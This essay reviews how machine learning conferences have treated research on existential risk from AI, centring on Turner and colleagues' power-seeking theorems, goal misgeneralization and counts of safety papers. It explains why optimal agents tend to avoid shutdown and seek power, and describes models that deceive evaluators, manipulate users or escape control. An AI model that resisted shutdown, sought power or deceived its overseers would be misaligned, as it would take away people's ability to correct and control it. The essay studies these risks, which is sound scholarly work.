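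Ngo and colleagues reply to the demand for evidence by reviewing what they call "emerging evidence" for the properties they describe. This works well for some of the properties, because researchers can watch a model game its reward and test whether a goal learned in one setting carries over to another. But until a system more capable than humans exists, they cannot observe whether it would use its abilities to disempower people. The objection is therefore strongest against the later steps of the argument, and it does not justify dismissing the whole paper as untestable.

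ICML now asks for falsifiable positions, and papers on both sides of the debate can partly meet that standard. New measurements could refute the claim by Ge and colleagues that the fastest growth is over, or the claim that models learn to behave well only when their inputs suggest they are being watched. But no experiment could test whether a society would lose control of its institutions over several decades, so the gradual disempowerment paper has to rely on history and reasoning about incentives, as papers on politics and economics often do.

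The review by Bareis and colleagues also has limits as evidence about NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They describe most of their findings with words such as "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so readers can't tell how many of the 81 papers have a given fault. They left out papers that mention existential risk only briefly, which would exclude most technical papers motivated by it. They also did their search before the paper on gradual disempowerment came out. They chose the two databases because they expected the publications there to have been rigorously scrutinized. If their criticisms are right, academic reviewers elsewhere have accepted many weak arguments, and a machine learning conference with stricter demands for evidence might have rejected some of the same papers for good reason.

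### Undefined terms and human comparisons

Bareis and colleagues complain that AGI is "notoriously ill-defined" in the papers they read, and the critics of AGI as a north-star goal agree that the term is contested. Vague terms can hide a gap in an argument. InstructGPT has a "goal" if the word means a tendency to follow instructions in more than one language, but its following instructions in French is very little evidence that it has a lasting plan for the world. The Violet Hour objected partly that Ngo and colleagues moved too quickly from the first sense of "goal" to the second.

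In a 2026 paper listed by ICML, Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński distinguish three meanings of "alignment" and argue that a measure that helps with one can do harm by the standards of another. They attribute this partly to different ideas about what the danger is. They advise authors to state the assumptions, including non-technical ones, that make them favour one meaning. An author who followed this advice would have to mention existential risk if it was the reason for the work, and leaving it out to please reviewers would add to the confusion about the word.

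Ngo and colleagues partly answer this by describing AGI in terms of what it can do, which may include surpassing people at many critical tasks. "Gradual Disempowerment" depends on the term even less, because its argument only requires AI to become a cheaper substitute for people in one job after another.

A related complaint is that writers describe machines as if they were people. Bareis and colleagues quote papers that expect AI to become conscious, to reason from its own view of the world or to learn of its "own mortality". The writers often assume these changes without explaining how they would happen.

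The complaint is fair to the papers they quote, but much less fair to the two that ICLR and ICML accepted. Ngo and colleagues use words such as "deceptively" and "power-seeking", which suggest a human schemer. A reader can replace these words with descriptions of behaviour without losing the argument: the system gives its evaluators a false impression because doing so earns more reward, and it gathers resources because they help with its task. Neither description requires consciousness. The argument in the gradual disempowerment paper doesn't even require a coordinated attempt by machines to gain power.

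### Missing institutions

The most common fault Bareis and colleagues found was that almost all of the 81 papers left out the political, economic and material conditions on which AI development depends. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep increasing. Bareis and colleagues connect this to a shortage of authors from the humanities and social sciences.

The paper on gradual disempowerment answers much of this, because it is about how voters, companies and governments would respond to AI. It also suggests why such papers are hard to review. An expert on reinforcement learning can judge whether Ngo and colleagues have described reward hacking correctly, but may know nothing about rentier states. A political scientist who could check that part of the argument is unlikely to be reviewing for ICML. This is a reason to find better reviewers, but it doesn't count against the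 argument.

### The wrong venue

Some reviewers may think an argument is sound and still not want it at their conference. The founders of a planned journal for alignment research regard this as a common problem. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), they ask for careful conceptual work that lacks "the right shape" for a machine learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve a score on an accepted benchmark. In a second post, on the journal's policies, they complain that the conferences put short-term capabilities ahead of long-term understanding and that conference reviewers are "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated".

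The founders have an interest in criticising their competitors. Their complaint is also broader than existential risk, since it would apply equally to an abstract theory of agents that was not motivated by concern about extinction. They acknowledge that the conferences have some strong papers on safety and alignment, and they criticise academic journals as slow, expensive and conservative.

Papers can also be too technical for a venue. In 2025, the NeurIPS position track turned away some "semi-technical papers". Engelhardt and Gorman explain that these papers raised questions that technical reviewers could answer better, and suggest that some might suit a workshop. These rejections don't show that NeurIPS was hostile to new methods.

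Research on existential risk has also met difficulty outside machine learning. Two economists wrote a paper on existential risk and economic growth and presented it at several conferences and seminars, where, according to one of them, audiences received it well. Journals then rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. One rejection came from a journal about the study of the future, whose editors found the results potentially interesting but objected to the topic. That objection, from outside the three conferences, is closer to hostility than anything in the account of Ngo and colleagues' rejection.

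Authors can address an objection to a paper's genre without adding evidence. Ngo and colleagues called their text a position paper, so ICLR's reviewers knew what to expect, and "Gradual Disempowerment" was submitted to a track for position papers. If these choices helped the papers do better, the format was at least part of the original difficulty.

### Neglect of present harms

Hazra and colleagues, Fujimoto and Benz, and Bareis and colleagues worry that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from problems that AI is causing now or will cause soon. Bareis and colleagues argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on one possible future leaves less for other things. They add that dramatic stories about rogue AI help AI companies by making their products seem powerful.

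This objection would hold even if the argument for existential risk were correct. A person may believe that AI could destroy humanity in fifty years and still think that researchers should work on hiring discrimination today. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio replies that extreme risks get too little attention. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he observes that people no longer systematically ridicule these risks, but he doubts that decision-makers vividly imagine what a catastrophe would mean.

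Whether or not the objection holds in politics, it is a poor reason to reject a conference paper. Governments may have to choose which of two laws to pass first, but ICLR accepted 5,355 papers for 2026, and one more on extinction would hardly have crowded out research on discrimination. The objection is stronger when conferences choose award winners and invited speakers, because there are few of them.

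### The risk or the genre

ICML accepted a paper with "existential risk" in its title, and ICLR accepted Ngo and colleagues' paper, which had no new experiments. Reviewers therefore did not rule out all papers on existential risk or all papers without new experiments, but they could still have held such papers to a higher standard than others.

The best comparison would be with equally speculative papers on other subjects. If a chair rejected the paper by Ngo and colleagues but accepted an essay, also without experiments, on how AI might transform education, that would suggest a prejudice against papers about catastrophic risk. If the chair rejected both, the problem would be speculation. ICLR keeps its rejected papers online with their reviews, so somebody could compare a few dozen papers of each kind and count how often reviewers complain about a lack of evidence. The single rejection that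 The Violet Hour describes cannot show which explanation is right, particularly as NeurIPS committees disagree about nearly a quarter of all papers.

In the available cases, the papers' genre explains their reception better than their subject does. ICLR accepted the same argument that one chair found too speculative when it was labelled a position paper, and ICML accepted a more alarming thesis once it had a track for such papers. The main evidence against this is the softer ICLR abstract, which would matter more if the authors had said that reviewers demanded it.

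A rule about genre can still affect some researchers more than others. Someone who predicts that a new method will help doctors can usually test it on medical scans, and reviewers will tolerate a hopeful sentence about the future alongside the results. But researchers who think a future system could escape human control can't test a system that nobody has built, and the closest they can get is an experiment on a weaker model. A chair who treats every speculative paper alike will therefore reject a larger share of the arguments for existential risk, even without prejudice against them. Authors who want to avoid rejection have a strong incentive to run the experiment on the weaker model and move their discussion of catastrophe to the last paragraph.

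## How authors changed their stated motivation

When researchers post drafts online, anyone can check whether a reason for the work disappeared between versions. Finding out why is harder, since authors also cut text to save space, correct mistakes or reach new readers. Among technical papers, the richest example is one that proves a theorem about power, by Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and four colleagues. They posted the first version in December 2019 and the seventh by June 2021. That December they presented the paper at NeurIPS as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers.

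### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro's AI drives rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. LeCun had dismissed such drives at the 2015 symposium. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that AI "never needed to evolve" and so had no survival instinct. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked whether an agent without such an instinct could still have reason to seek power.

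They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate γ, so an agent with γ close to 1 gives distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

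Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a small example. An agent can take some candy and stay with it forever, or it can wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug, and stay with that forever. Suppose each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, with no extra reward for keeping options open. For a far-sighted agent, only the final state matters, and each of the three is equally likely to be the best. Two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions.

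Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward under the best policy, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the current state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The best of n random rewards between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. For a far-sighted agent, the waiting state therefore has a power of 2/3, and the candy state, which offers no choice, has a power of 1/2.

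If shutdown replaces the candy, the example becomes a safety problem. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so shutdown is optimal only if that state has the highest reward. With 1,000 possible final states and random rewards, the chance of this is one in 1,000.

The early proofs required the rewards of different states to be independent draws from the same distribution. By 2021 the team had replaced this condition with a counting argument. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a better-connected alternative produces one that favours staying on. When one choice leaves open a copy of every option the other does, and a further condition on which states the agent can reach is met, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the other. The paper uses "most reward functions" in this sense, so a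 tie also counts as "most".

The title also needs the word "tend", because Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which an agent that cares little about the future has a 91 percent chance of doing best by taking the route with fewer options.

### From preprint to spotlight

"Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power", as the first preprint was titled, later became "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". "Farsighted" is a technical condition, and the new title kept the alarming part, "Tend to Seek Power", so these changes don't suggest an attempt to hide the subject. The abstracts changed more than the title did.

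| Version | The sceptics | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint from before June 2021 | They "have voiced skepticism" | Agents might behave in "undesirable ways, including rationally preventing deactivation and correction" |
| NeurIPS 2021 | They "point out" that agents need not have human-like instincts | Seeking power is often optimal where someone can shut down or destroy the agent |
| NeurIPS 2022 sequel | Not mentioned | Training may produce agents that "seek power over humans" |

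In the published abstract of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) are more polite to sceptics than in an earlier version, and they no longer call resistance to shutdown undesirable. They also do not explain why it would matter if an agent kept its options open. In the earlier introduction, they were more direct, writing that AI systems "might seek to gain power over humans as part of their environment" and citing Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the planet into computing equipment to prove a mathematical conjecture.

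The authors also weakened their scientific claims. In the second version, they presented a theorem as showing that far-sighted optimal agents "will usually acquire resources". By the seventh, they presented the claim about resource acquisition only as a conjecture. In a 2020 draft, they concluded that most learning agents in the real world probably have optimal policies that seek power. In 2021, they cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. But in an introduction quoted by Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they still describe their work as "grounding the claim that highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power".

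At least one of these corrections came from an online discussion. An early version included the claim that it is "always robustly instrumental" to take actions that give strictly more control over the future. A reader gave an example where this seemed to fail. Turner agreed that the claim was badly worded and said that the new version put more emphasis on the symmetries an environment must have for the result to hold.

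Another reader, who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper, complained that it had about 19 non-trivial definitions but no simple description of the environments its main claim covers. For example, the exact symmetry does not hold in a version of Pac-Man with a ghost that moves at random, because no policy can guarantee a particular ending. This reader advised people not to cite the paper as proof of a core argument about AI risk, even if NeurIPS or ICML accepted it. Turner rejected most of the criticism but agreed that the paper needed to explain more clearly when the theorems apply.

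Both readers took part in a discussion among people interested in AI alignment, and they objected to overstatement and obscurity rather than to talk of catastrophe. The 2021 version thanks the anonymous reviewers for "valuable feedback" without describing it. Not all of the paper's growing caution should therefore be attributed to a hostile conference.

The paper became more explicit about disaster in one place, probably partly because NeurIPS changed its rules. The 2020 draft has a "Broader Impact" section, which NeurIPS had just made compulsory, where the authors wrote that they did "not foresee a negative impact". In 2021, when the NeurIPS checklist asked only about negative impacts, they wrote that the theory might help someone "build power-seeking agents which disempower humans", but they thought the benefit of understanding the problem outweighed this danger.

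*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and acknowledges funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so readers could also see the motive there. The conference's web page for the paper gives no sign of it. The keywords listed are "Theory" and "Reinforcement Learning and Planning", so a count of safety papers by keyword would miss one of the best-known examples.

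### A more open sequel

A year later, NeurIPS accepted a second paper on the subject, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). Turner and Tadepalli begin the abstract by saying that AI systems will pose "enormous risks", as well as enormous benefits, if they generally have incentives to seek power, and end it by warning about agents that "seek power over humans". In the introduction, they speculate that such agents "would take power from humanity".

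The mathematics is also more general, because it no longer assumes that the agent is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. A procedure is retargetable if swapping parts of the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. An agent that maximises utility will choose death. If someone swaps the utility of death with that of either fruit, the agent will choose that fruit instead. There are six ways to assign the three utilities, and in four of them the agent chooses a fruit and survives.

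If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct variants that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli apply this to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player's first move can be "down" or one of four others. A procedure that learns each move's reward by trial and error favours those four over "down" by at least four to one.

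Under this definition, even a procedure that picks a first move at random counts as retargetable, since it has a four-in-five chance of picking one of the other four. "Seek" therefore has a much weaker meaning in the theorem than in the warning about humans. Turner and Tadepalli connect the two by arguing that people will want general systems they can direct towards many tasks, and that this flexibility will make power-seeking more likely. They label this part of the paper speculation.

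The sequel had the same lead author and a similar kind of theorem, and NeurIPS accepted it even though it stated the danger more openly. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that authors must hide existential risk to get in. But it is only one paper, and a spotlight the year before may have made the subject seem respectable.

### What the acceptance had certified

The reviewers of the 2021 paper "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" could check its definitions and proofs and judge whether the results would interest other researchers. They did not have to decide whether real AI systems would try to disempower people. The paper's title and its status as a NeurIPS spotlight make this easy to overlook when someone cites it in an argument about human extinction.

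The philosopher David Thorstad examined that argument in detail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. An argument for existential risk needs the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the theorem falls well short of establishing it.

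One of his objections is that the theorem is mainly about resisting shutdown. Resisting shutdown matters if a system is already trying to take over, because people might otherwise switch it off, but the theorem does not show that a system would try to take over in the first place. An agent that is better placed to achieve its goals has more power in Turner and colleagues' sense, even if its goal is to save the whales.

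Thorstad also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so a designer could keep the agent harmlessly occupied. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off. But then we also can't infer much from the number of states about whether the agent would avoid shutdown. This is a strong objection, because the result seems to depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

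Finally, Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less will shut down. Most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on, but that matters only if its designers could easily have given it one of those rearrangements by mistake.

Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In the 2020 draft, they wrote that they did not expect anyone to build powerful agents with random goals. They argued that designers should have a specific reason to believe that a reward function is safe, since so many are not. In 2021 they acknowledged that designers try to choose good reward functions but added that this might be difficult. The disagreement is therefore about how closely training can control what a system values, which the theorem does not address.

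Turner later became a severe critic of this line of work. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post about the original paper, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do. During training, a reward changes the network's behaviour, but the trained network doesn't necessarily pursue reward. A trained system can therefore behave very differently from the optimal policy for its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli had already made this point in a footnote in 2022, and Turner credits the sequel with treating rewards more realistically.

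Accepting the paper still looks reasonable by the usual standard for theory papers, since Turner still considers its technical claims correct, though he doubts their relevance. Asking the authors to remove every reference to danger would not have helped reviewers assess that relevance. A reviewer who took the stated motivation seriously would have had more reason to ask whether trained systems resemble optimal ones.

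### A system that changes its users

Krakovna classed five papers at ICLR's 2019 safety workshop as long-term, including one by Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives. The September 2020 preprint of that work, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, starts with a much more familiar problem.

A website's owner judges its article recommendation system by how accurately it predicts what people will click. The system can improve its score by learning more about its users, or by showing them material that makes them more predictable. For example, if it turns people with varied interests into people who only read about football, it will make fewer mistakes. The paper's term for this is auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour.

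The system's owner wants it to get better at predicting people's tastes, not to change them. The preprint calls an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A change to the learning algorithm or training procedure could reveal the incentive, and a system that had only predicted people's tastes might then start to shape them. The preprint proposes managing these incentives, which could discourage manipulation in general without requiring anyone to foresee every form it might take.

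Some people may care about this problem because they dislike what social media does to its users. Others may be thinking of a far more capable system that learns to control the people who evaluate it. The opening example of recommendation systems lets the first group see the point without considering the second group's concern. It may have made the paper easier to publish, but it is also a good example, since recommendation systems already interact with a great many people and websites record what they click.

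The contrast with the workshop is weaker evidence of reframing than the power-seeking paper's successive abstracts, because the label "long-term" for the workshop paper came from Krakovna. Readers may see long-term importance in work that its authors would be willing to motivate in several ways.

### Goal misgeneralization and its earlier name

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2022) first appeared as a 2021 preprint titled "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning". Both names refer to an agent that remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

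In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent to open chests, for which it needed keys. Collecting keys was a good strategy during training, and the agent came to treat it as a goal. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and neglected the chests. The paper formally distinguishes this kind of failure from a loss of ability, as when an agent fails to open chests because it has forgotten how to move.

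The first title places the problem within robustness, a popular subject at these conferences. The later title, presented to ICML's readers, describes the failure more directly and uses a more distinctive alignment idea. The change suggests that authors do not always adopt safer vocabulary for publication.

The experiments used Procgen, a set of computer-generated games that other researchers had designed to test generalization. According to the paper, no earlier academic work had focused on the problem, but a reviewer could understand it through this standard benchmark. The researchers also found that more varied training levels can reduce the failure by helping the agent distinguish the real goal from things that usually accompany it.

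Other researchers then had something definite to build on. Agents are usually trained to maximise their average score across many environments. Suppose keys and chests require different behaviour in only one level out of 1,000. An agent that scores nothing there loses at most a tiny fraction of its average, so training may leave the mistake in place. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible score and its own. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) investigates minimising the largest expected regret instead, which makes the one bad level matter a great deal.

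The 2025 paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist under approximate training for the average score, but not under approximate training for minimax regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods also did better than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal policy. The abstract mentions "safe generalization" and the risk that agents will pursue the wrong goal, but not catastrophe. Readers can follow the theorem and check the experiments without assuming that catastrophe is possible.

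Connecting the research to extinction requires a further argument, which Thorstad doubts. He accepts that agents may misgeneralize to some degree but notes that many known examples involve very simple systems. A model trained on vast amounts of text can easily explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. Thorstad also told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

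The answer shows that a language model can interpret an instruction less crudely than a game-playing agent follows a reward. But a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do after extensive training to achieve results in the world, particularly if it could gain by saying one thing and doing another. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's argument depends on that possibility.

### Accidents, hazards and advice to authors

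*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, is the best-known example of the more modest vocabulary and predates all these papers. It discusses "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of AI systems. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it to be careful, or cover up a mess because its designers rewarded it for not seeing any.

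Amodei and colleagues mentioned the debate about superintelligence in their introduction, but argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Authors rarely state their reason for a change of emphasis so clearly. Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, also helped bring alignment to the NIPS workshops of those years.

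*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) did something similar with the term "hazards", which can include both a misleading road sign and a system that seeks power. The broad term suited the paper's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, who wanted the safety community to grow. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave related advice in *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field* (2022). They stressed that machine learning makes progress through well-defined metrics, so researchers who want the field to work on a safety problem should give it something to measure.

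### The case for reframing

Reviewers have only a few hours for each paper and know most about methods like their own. If "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" had begun with ten paragraphs about superintelligence, some reviewers might never have reached its distinction between losing an ability and acquiring the wrong goal. A narrower introduction directs reviewers to the part they can judge.

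Changing the stated motivation can also bring in people who would never have looked for research on existential risk. Someone who designs training environments can work on minimax regret because the problem is interesting or because they want to keep robots from breaking things. If the result reduces the chance of a catastrophe, it does so regardless of what the researcher believed about existential risk.

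Narrower claims are also easier to disprove. Researchers can test whether varied training reduces goal misgeneralization and could learn within months that it does not. The claim that the same method will prevent a future system from taking over cannot be tested this way. The power-seeking paper supports this argument, because readers found errors and missing conditions in its precise statements, while the broad dispute over machine "instincts" had continued for years.

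Authors can change their stated motivation without concealing the original one. Amodei and colleagues said what they were setting aside and why. Other authors could do the same in two sentences of the introduction, one naming the long-term concern and one explaining what the experiments can and cannot show about it.

### The case against it

If authors leave out the main reason for their work, reviewers can't question it. Thorstad's objection that the agents in these experiments are too simple would matter little for a paper about how agents generalize in games. It becomes important when someone uses the same paper as evidence about superintelligent systems, after peer review is over. Readers supplied the missing motive for Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper, whose abstract never mentions existential risk. Thorstad himself lists it among academic defences of concern about that risk.

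Authors may also drift towards whatever they can publish. Optimal policies attract theorists because they have exact definitions and allow proofs, whereas the behaviour of trained networks is messier. Turner spent several years working carefully on optimal policies and was later dissatisfied with what that work revealed about trained networks. There is no sign that reviewers pushed him towards optimal policies, since he used them from the start. But a conference that rewards theorems gives all authors a reason to choose problems that allow proofs.

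Broad labels also make safetywashing easier. For example, varied training helps an agent pursue the right goal, but it can also make the agent better at many other tasks, which a company would want even without an interest in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that authors measure both effects, but an author who mentions no long-term purpose has no obvious reason to do so.

The arguments for and against omitting a paper's motivation depend on what it would have told the reader. A proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's fears, so it matters little if a purely mathematical paper doesn't mention extinction. The omission matters more when the choice of experiment makes sense only in light of a long-term concern, because readers need to know the concern to judge whether it was the right experiment.

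### Reviewers and other causes

Showing that reviewers caused a change requires a request in the reviews and a matching later revision, not just two versions of a paper. The correction to "always robustly instrumental" did follow a matching request, but it came from an online reader. The new answer about societal harm fits the change in the NeurIPS checklist, though the authors never gave that as their reason. The change from "Objective Robustness" to "Goal Misgeneralization" could simply reflect a search for a better name.

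Critics of existential-risk arguments also retitle their papers. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* opens almost identically to his 2026 paper. The title changed from one about the limits of some theorems to one naming the thesis they were supposed to support. The broader title better suits the later paper, which also discusses informal arguments at length. Readers might be tempted to see the same kind of change as strategic if an author worried about extinction had made it.

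By 2025 some authors stated their concern about existential risk openly, as in the ICML title of the paper on gradual disempowerment. That was a position paper, so it had to argue that the danger exists. The paper on minimax regret, published the same year, had an abstract about grid worlds, and its theorem and experiments could be judged without reference to that risk.

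## Counts of accepted papers, awards and links between research communities

Ten leading AI conferences accepted 34 papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, mostly after 2023. Silva and Oduro (2026) obtained these figures in *Whose Safety?* by having language models sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers, 59 percent of them from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

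A first model picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A second kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other aim. Silva and Oduro repeated that second step with a model from another company, and the two models agreed on 85 percent of papers, though much of that agreement could have occurred by chance. One of the researchers checked 34 disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. Errors of this size could easily produce a difference of a few dozen papers, though not a 13-fold rise in share.

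The conferences therefore publish far more safety research than they used to, but it is harder to tell how much of it is framed in terms of existential risk. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72 percent of the safety papers. Only 28 papers are mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or the control of models that might resist their overseers.

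Silva and Oduro treat those 28 papers as all of the field's work on catastrophic risk. That count is too low because they sorted papers by subject, not motive. Another 113 papers are on scalable oversight, or how people could supervise systems that know more than they do, and many researchers work on this because they fear losing control of such systems. Counting all 2,182 papers would be too high, since people also study how neural networks work internally to fix ordinary errors. Of the safety abstracts, 37 percent contain no mention of harm.

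Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, although the number of papers rose from about six to about eight. Its share fell because other safety research grew much faster.

Silva and Oduro criticize safety researchers for neglecting racism, and found that none of the 2,182 abstracts names Black communities. Their figures also bear on the complaint that work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on present harms. Papers on AI ethics rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same years and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total, so safety research grew without shrinking ethics research overall. But at the machine learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 percent.

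### How the definition changes the count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, says in *How we define AI safety tools* that there are "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out" of safety research, and it chose a very broad definition. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research.

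ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, are inconsistent with that series. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with an American author, whereas the earlier percentages imply about 13,500, even though researchers published more in the later period. ETO has probably changed its data or its method.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Safety keywords such as "existential risk" and "power-seeking" are distinctive, but "testing" and "human feedback" appear in papers on almost any topic. In a trial, the safety keywords matched 31 of 75 unrelated papers. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model read the matches and discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics.

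| Count | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 on both safety and ethics | 2.8% without the mixed papers |
| Silva and Oduro | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

The last two shares are similar, even though the teams mostly counted different papers. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers in their own data to papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Their model put only 27 percent of these under safety, with 31 percent under the reliability and explanation of narrower systems, 32 percent under general machine learning and 10 percent under ethics.

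Much of the difference comes from robustness. If a paper showed how to stop an image classifier from mistaking a slightly altered stop sign for a speed limit sign, Roytburg and Miller would count it as safety. Silva and Oduro would not, because they count work on such attacks only when the target is a large language model or an AI agent. Adversarial examples were the largest topic at ICLR's 2019 safety workshop, but only 127 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers are classed as adversarial robustness, with red-teaming in a separate category.

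The search terms affected the results even more in *AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025). In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers on AI that contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with designing, training, running or retiring a system. They added papers by following references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight kinds of risk.

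The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, including how classifiers fail when some training labels are wrong. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that argued directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than the effort to prevent extinction. They worry that people who doubt the existential risk will feel excluded from the field, or will resist safety measures in general.

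Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is good evidence that many people worked on safe AI for ordinary engineering reasons. It is weaker evidence about proportions, because a search for "robust" also finds papers on methods that tolerate outliers, which statisticians have long called robust. The review did exclude papers that didn't clearly give a need for safe AI as a motive. Its search ended just before safety papers became common at the main conferences.

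*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) selects papers differently and reaches almost the opposite result. It analyses 3,555 papers chosen to represent the safety and ethics traditions, and finds that safety research has mainly been "anticipatory", with a focus on risks from AI capabilities. Both results can be accurate, because the earlier one covers everything that engineers call safe or robust, while this one covers a research tradition.

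None of these teams reports how many papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR give existential risk as a reason for the work. Counting them would require reading the introductions, because authors often leave existential risk out of the abstract, as Turner and colleagues did in their paper on power-seeking.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller also studied collaboration. They labelled 4,564 authors as working on safety, ethics or both, based on the keywords in their papers, and excluded anyone with only one paper. Collaborations were between authors of the same kind in 83.1 percent of cases. Of the collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author; the figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. The overall figure is probably higher than both because it excludes authors who worked on both subjects. Randomly shuffling the labels did not produce a separation this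 strong.

They also describe the links between the two communities as extremely fragile because so few people maintain them, but their evidence for this is less convincing. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but the figure is still 52.9 percent when the labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration would therefore exist in any network with a few very prolific members. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cuts the figure to zero in both the real and the randomised networks.

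Ethics researchers are about as far from one another in the co-authorship network as they are from safety researchers. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors, 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each field, and 23.6 percent of pairs of safety authors.

The separation could still affect peer review at NeurIPS, which for several years grouped safety with fairness. An area chair from one community might know few people to ask about papers from the other. But researchers can read, cite and fairly review each other's work without writing papers together, so a lack of co-authorship is weak evidence of hostility.

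### Awards and talks

In 2024, ICML gave a Best Paper award to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a paper on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Khan, Hughes and colleagues predict that models "will surpass human expertise", which would leave non-experts overseeing experts. They tested debate, in which two language models argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks one, and compared it with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single model.

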